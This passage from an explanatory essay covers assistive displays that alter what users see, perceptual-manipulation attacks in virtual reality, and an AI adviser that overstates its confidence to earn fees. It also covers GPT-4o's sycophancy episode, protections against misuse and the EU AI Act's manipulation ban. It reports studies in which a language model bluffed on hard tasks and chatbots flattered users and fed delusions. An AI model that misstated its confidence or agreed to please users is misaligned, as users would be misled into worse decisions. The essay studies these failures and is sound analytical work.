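| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor does better by investigating before she decides. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the effort leaves her 0.120. With an AI system that identifies every severe case without error, she treats those patients at once. Treatment would harm two in three of the rest, and the possible gain from finding the others is too small to justify the effort, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, about 18 per cent less than before, because the low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. The doctor is still better off, because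 she no longer spends any effort investigating.

The information has therefore made her patients worse off on average, although she made no mistake and could have ignored it. This happens because she bears the effort while her patients bear the results. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the quality of decisions in this way when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. With three or more states it can, and making the advice more informative may lower quality further before raising it.

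This result is mathematical and doesn't measure how often real doctors behave this way. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record follow-up tests, reviews of records and checks, as well as final decisions. The same applies to a pilot with an altered display. If she stops looking at her other instruments, her landings may stay good until the display fails.

### A test protocol

A test that covers all of this would randomly assign people to an assisted group or a control group. The control group makes the same number of attempts, always without help. The assisted group goes through four phases:

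| Phase | What the assisted group experiences | What the phase tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | An accurate display | Starting ability, and the errors that the assistant has to learn |
| Assisted | An altered display | The immediate effect on results, beliefs and feeling of control |
| Disclosed | The same display, after a full explanation | Whether the benefit depends on the user not knowing |
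| Withdrawn | An accurate display, on the same day and a week later | After-effects and lasting benefit |

All participants should agree at the start to take part in a study that may alter displays. They can't unlearn an explanation once they have heard it, so the disclosed phase always has to follow the assisted one. Another group should hear the explanation before its first assisted attempt, to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of practice.

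Some participants should get an assistant with a deliberately wrong model of them. The assistant could use another participant's model. If that helps as much as the participant's own model, fitting the assistant to each user adds nothing, and the same magnification for everyone might work as well. The assistant could also reverse the correction, so that the display shrinks the tilt for someone who already underestimates it. This reversal shows how much harm a bad inference can do and how soon people notice. It should be run in a simulator, as should the next test.

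In that test, the tilt sensor sticks during a flight. Researchers record how long the pilot takes to notice, what she does next and whether she lands safely. They should do the same with the control group, because an accurate indicator can stick too. These measurements would replace assumptions like Boeing's about how fast pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS.

Finally, researchers should ask participants whether they endorse the alteration now that they understand it. They can then let each person choose whether to have it on for several more flights. It is worth asking again after participants have seen how they flew once it was withdrawn, because they will then know more about how it affects them. Their approval then would not show that concealing the alteration earlier was right.

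### Interpreting an invented set of results

The following results are invented. Suppose that 120 people fly a simulated lander, 60 in each group, and the assistant exaggerates the tilt indicator.

| Phase | Successful landings, assisted group | Successful landings, control group | Underestimation of tilt, assisted group | Underestimation of tilt, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 40% | 40% | 5° | 5° |
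| Assisted | 70% | 50% | 2° | 4.5° |
| Disclosed | 68% | 54% | 2° | 4° |
| Withdrawn, same day | 43% | 56% | 6° | 4° |
| Withdrawn, a week later | 51% | 57% | 4.5° | 4° |

The assisted group improved by 30 percentage points when the help began, but the control group improved by 10 through practice alone, so the assistance accounts for about 20 points of the gain. The assisted group also judged the tilt more accurately, which supports the hypothesis that the display improved their beliefs. Explaining the assistance in the disclosed phase did little harm, as the landing rate was 68 per cent and beliefs were as accurate as before.

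On the day the help ended, the assisted group landed 43 per cent of the time, slightly more often than at the start, while people who had practised without help landed 56 per cent of the time. A study without this control group might report a small lasting benefit. The assisted group now underestimated the tilt by 6 degrees, more than at the start, which suggests that they had learned to discount the exaggerated pointer and kept discounting the accurate one. This after-effect was gone a week later.

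The groups were still 6 points apart a week later, possibly because the assisted group had missed some useful practice. If landing rates within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so a 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 6-point gap could easily be.

Suppose also that people who got another participant's model landed 67 per cent of the time in the assisted phase. Personal fitting would then add about 3 percentage points at most, and a fixed exaggeration would be simpler to explain and check. Suppose too that when the sensor stuck, 12 of the 60 people in the assisted group noticed within ten seconds, compared with 31 in the control group. With results like these, a designer could defend a fixed, disclosed exaggeration on a craft with a second tilt sensor, but would have no good case for using it to train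 pilots who will later fly without it.

After the explanation, 48 of the 60 assisted participants wanted to keep the exaggerated display. After seeing their results from the phase when it was withdrawn, only 33 still did. The 15 who changed their minds had learned something important to them that the first explanation left out, so the designer should add it before asking anyone else to agree.

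## How the same methods can be misused

Assistive state estimation leads people to true beliefs only because its designers set the target to the assistant's honest estimate of the state. A company that wanted a pilot to keep flying in bad weather could change the target to "the craft is level" and keep everything else, including what the system had learned about how she reads the indicator.

A system that reinterprets its user's input can just as easily serve someone else. Suppose a woman steers a powered wheelchair whose software infers where she wants to go, and a shop pays the manufacturer to give it double weight among the possible destinations. If her joystick movements make the library 60 per cent likely and the shop 40, the weighted figures are 43 and 57, so the chair drifts towards the shop. If she steers firmly enough to make the library 95 per cent likely, the shop gets only about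 10 per cent and the chair goes to the library, so she would rarely notice it going against a clear instruction.

There are three routes to harm:

| Route to harm | Example with the tilt indicator | Effect of a better model of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A changed objective | The display makes a dangerous tilt look safe | The deception works better |
| An honest objective with a wrong user model | The display doubles the tilt for a pilot who already reads it correctly | The error shrinks |
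| An objective that rewards approval | The display shows whatever tilt the pilot likes to see | The display pleases her more but informs her no better |

Collecting more data about the user prevents harm only when the harm comes from a wrong model of the user. If the system has a bad objective, more data makes it more dangerous. When a designer collects data to help a pilot, someone else could use the same data to mislead the pilot.

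### Altered views in virtual and mixed reality

Virtual-reality headsets already use hidden alterations for harmless purposes. In *redirected walking*, the headset slowly rotates the scene so that a person who thinks she is walking straight ahead actually walks in a curve and stays inside a small room. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Khamis and colleagues, 2022) examines what could happen if a designer wanted to hurt the user. In two workshops, eight researchers and designers invented 19 scenarios. In seven scenarios, the program steered the user's body, for example towards a staircase. Others relied on a mismatch between the virtual and real rooms, such as a virtual chair where there was no real one.

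A person who falls in this way may think she just tripped. The workshop participants considered this important because someone who blames herself may be tricked the same way again. Tseng and colleagues also wrote two programs that used published techniques against the user, but did not test them on people because of the risk of injury. Their work shows that such attacks are feasible, but not how likely they are or what a victim would notice.

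*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested milder attacks on 21 people. The researchers told participants the study was about the effects of wearing a headset. The headset showed the real room through a camera and could add virtual objects. In one task, participants watched a box on a real computer screen and had to click as soon as it turned from red to green. The headset sometimes placed a virtual box over part of the view. The researchers counted a correct click as slow if the response time was outside the group's normal range in an earlier round without virtual objects.

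| Virtual box | Clicked while the real box was red | Slow, among correct clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Green, while the real box was red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red, while the real box was red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Green, as the real box turned green | – | 14 of 21 |
| Red, as the real box turned green | – | 16 of 21 |
| None, in the same round | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| None, in the earlier round | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

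The virtual boxes were slightly out of place and partly transparent, so participants could still see the real box. Even a virtual box of the right colour slowed most people down. Participants also became slower when there was no virtual box, apparently because they had grown wary. Everyone faced the attacks in the same order, so other effects of that order could account for some or all of this slowdown.

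In interviews, 14 of 20 participants said they had at first thought the attacks were technical glitches. Some thought the virtual objects were there to help them. Ten suspected the researchers had planned the disturbances, and two worked out the study's full purpose, but the attacks still affected them. One participant noticed that a virtual green box had matched the real one, decided to rely on the virtual boxes, and then clicked on a red one.

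Another task tested whether people would notice something important in the real world. While participants counted virtual playing cards, an instruction to raise their hands appeared on the real screen, grew larger and eventually flashed. Thirteen of the 21 reacted only after the cards had disappeared, including 10 of the 16 whom the researchers had reminded to stay aware of their surroundings. Cheng, Tian and colleagues do not generalize these results to the wider population, since most participants were young and had a technical education. They add that programs with no hostile purpose can cause similar harm, and cite research on injuries and deaths among players of the mobile game Pokémon Go.

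An attacker can also interfere with a user's actions. *Just stop doing everything for now!* (Sajid, Bukhari et al., 2025) studies an attack in shared mixed reality in which a person selects and drags one object but a different one moves. Internal-to-real dynamics transfer also replaces the action a user chose, but to produce the result she expected.

### Advisers that profit from sounding sure

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested a confidence adjustment meant to help people make better decisions. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) considers an AI adviser that misstates its confidence to earn more. For each task, a user can do the work herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the AI a smaller fee to attempt it. The AI knows whether its chance of success is high or low. An honest AI reports this truthfully, while a strategic one reports whichever brings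 in the most fees over time. The user doesn't know which kind of AI she has or how capable it is, and she learns whether it would have succeeded at a task only if she gives it that task.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic AIs is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game, so it can't last when both sides respond sensibly to each other. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the AI could claim high confidence on hard tasks without damaging its reputation.

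Concern for future fees reduces this bluffing in some cases but doesn't end it. Suppose a hard task has a 15 per cent chance of success and one failure would lose the user's trust. If the AI gives the current fee more than about 46 per cent of the weight and the next fee the rest, it does best to bluff on every hard task. If it gives the next fee more weight than that, it bluffs on only some of them. Within this range, increasing the weight on the next fee doesn't reduce the bluffing further, and a user who trusts the AI more faces more bluffs because she excuses failures more readily.

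The researchers then had a language model play the AI and told it the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it would probably fail. This was less than the theory predicted, partly because the model underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. On real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked how confident it was outside the game, and by 19 points in the game. In the game, its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right.

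Arghal and colleagues combine the model's reporting habits with the two-round game and calculate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the benefit that an honest AI would have given her. A user who knows exactly how the AI distorts its reports would still lose about 48 per cent, because 71 per cent of the first user's loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

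A simplified example shows why. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs 6 and delegating it to the AI costs 3. Out of 100 tasks, 50 are easy for the AI, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 50 are hard, with a 15 per cent chance. Compared with doing the task herself, delegating an easy one gains her 2 on average and delegating a hard one loses her 5.5. The AI reports high confidence on every easy task and on 28 of the hard ones.

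| Reports and user | Easy tasks delegated | Hard tasks delegated | Gain over doing everything herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Distorted reports, taken at face value | 50 | 28 | −54 |
| Distorted reports, correctly discounted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who understands the distortion knows that a confident report means only a 63 per cent chance of success. Delegating is worthwhile only at 70 per cent or more, so she delegates nothing. This avoids the loss of 54, but she can't get back the 100 because she can't tell which of the 78 confident reports are about easy tasks.

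Scepticism can even leave a user worse off than believing every report. This can happen when every AI in the calculation is strategic but most are able, and the user's mistaken ideas about them make the user too suspicious. Changing the payment might work better than changing the user, but paying the AI only for successes would not be enough, because it would still gain from a 15 per cent chance of a fee. In the simplified example, bluffing would stop being profitable within a single task only if the AI also had to pay a penalty of more than 0.53 for each failure.

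In these experiments, researchers gave one language model a reason to exaggerate and tested it with a simulated user. The results do not show that commercial assistants have the same aim. However, Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can produce manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down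 ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own written guidelines for its models. OpenAI's stated aims were honest, but part of the model's training rewarded something else.

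In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough measurement of how common this behaviour is. They tested 11 models from several companies and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

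The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they had been right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic responses more and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains its models on user approval or measures success by continued use therefore has a reason to keep them sycophantic.

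*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed more extreme conversations, in which users had developed delusional beliefs. In 37.5 per cent of messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant. The study selected conversations that had gone wrong, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The logs alone also can't show how much the chatbots contributed to the delusions.

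### Why agreeing is different from compensating

A sycophantic chatbot and a compensating display both adapt to a user's mistakes, but for different ends. The tilt indicator adapts to how the pilot *reads* angles, and it aims to give her the same true belief about the craft's tilt even if she changes her mind about it. A sycophantic chatbot adapts to what its user currently *believes*, so its answer changes when she changes her mind. An assistant that brakes for a pilot can make her belief true, because the craft then stops where she expected. A chatbot's agreement doesn't have this effect, since praising a bad business plan doesn't bring in customers.

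*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement can raise a person's confidence without bringing her nearer to the truth. In its version of a classic puzzle, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess that each number is two more than the last. A sycophantic chatbot might then offer 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess.

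The weight the user should give this example depends on how the chatbot chose it. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 ordered sets of three even numbers (with repeats allowed), but only 8 in which each number is two more than the last. If the chatbot had drawn the example at random from everything that fits the rule, 8, 10, 12 would be 125 times as likely under the user's narrow rule as under the true one, and she would be right to become much more confident. But if the chatbot picked the example to match her guess, it would have picked the same one whichever rule was true, so the example is no evidence for either. A user who doesn't know the examples are chosen this way will become more certain with every round, even if she reasons perfectly.

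The experiment had 557 participants, who gave a guess and a confidence rating in each of three rounds. Of those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent of those using OpenAI's default GPT-5.1 did, close to the 8.4 per cent among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Both kinds of chatbot also increased people's confidence. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the confirming group, which could have affected the comparison somewhat, but the gap in success is large. In this task, random examples helped people more than examples chosen with their opinions in mind.

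A chatbot restricted to true statements can still strengthen a user's false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user talking to such a chatbot. The restriction reduced the growth of false beliefs but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could pick facts that supported the user's view. Suppose a claim is false and ten studies have tested it. Each study had a 40 per cent chance of supporting the claim, and would have had a 60 per cent chance if the claim were true. Four studies support it and six don't. Someone who starts undecided and sees all ten should think the claim 31 per cent likely. If she sees only the four supporting studies and takes them for a fair sample, she will think it 84 per cent likely.

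### Protections and their weak points

Recording every alteration could help protect against misuse. For a tilt indicator, the record would contain the sensor reading, the displayed reading and the belief the assistant was trying to produce in the user. An investigator could then check whether that belief matched the assistant's actual estimate of the tilt. But someone other than the operator would need to control the record, because a dishonest operator could falsify it. The record would also show how each user misreads things, which would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. This protection works less well for a chatbot, because it can leave out six of ten studies without altering any statement, and there is no original answer to compare with the one it gave.

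Access to the unaltered view lets people check for themselves. Cheng, Tian and colleagues propose a reliable command that turns off everything virtual in a headset, and marks that show which program produced each object. Both help someone who has become suspicious, but most participants in their study assumed the attacks were glitches, so many people might never use the command. In the driving study with delayed pictures, the unaltered view was harder to use than the altered one. Labels can also fail to change how people respond. In one sycophancy experiment, participants who learned that the advice came from an AI were influenced as much as those who thought a person had written it.

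Outside auditors could test a system on simulated users with known biases and check whether its displays bring the users' beliefs closer to the truth. For virtual reality, Tseng and colleagues suggest that app stores check which manipulations a program uses and that headsets monitor the gap between real and virtual movement. Harmless redirected walking also produces such a gap, so someone would still have to judge the purpose of any movement a headset flagged. Audits must also reproduce the incentives that a system faces in use. In the confidence game, asking the model how sure it was, with no fees at stake, would have revealed about half of the overconfidence it showed when it could earn fees. A model can also change after an audit. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

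Banning alterations in the domains where mistakes are most harmful avoids some of these difficulties. A regulator could allow exaggerated pointers in games but forbid altered prices, drug doses or safety warnings. Such rules are easy to check on a device with one purpose, but harder to check on a general chatbot, which may discuss a film and a medical decision in the same conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not expect so many people to seek deeply personal advice.

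### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI altogether. Its ban on manipulation has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that a person is not conscious of, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
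- As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act's explanatory text says the provider need not have intended the harm, and mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make such manipulation easier. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

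A virtual-reality program that secretly steered its user towards a staircase would very probably break the law. An adviser that exaggerated its confidence would meet the first three conditions if it did so on purpose and the user hired it as a result. Losing a small fee is unlikely to count as significant harm, but losing the user's savings on bad investment advice could. The law is harder to apply to chatbots that learned from users' ratings to agree with them. Their effect on a person in a delusional state may be serious, but it is debatable whether a technique that nobody chose is "purposefully" manipulative.

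The tilt indicator's exaggeration is hidden from the pilot and changes what she does, but it would normally be legal because it helps her make an informed decision and should make the landing safer. It could become illegal if the assistant's model of her were wrong and the exaggeration made a crash likely, even if the designers meant well, because the Act covers effects as well as aims. A court would still have to decide whether a false reading meant to inform her was a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique.

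Because of the harm condition, Article 5 does not give people a general right to know that a system is altering what they see. A designer can conceal a helpful alteration for years without violating it. Tseng and colleagues propose a "right to perceptual integrity" for virtual and similar environments, modelled on data-protection law and accompanied by a right to consent. If such a right extended to instruments, designers would need the pilot's agreement before exaggerating her tilt indicator, even if the exaggeration helped her land.
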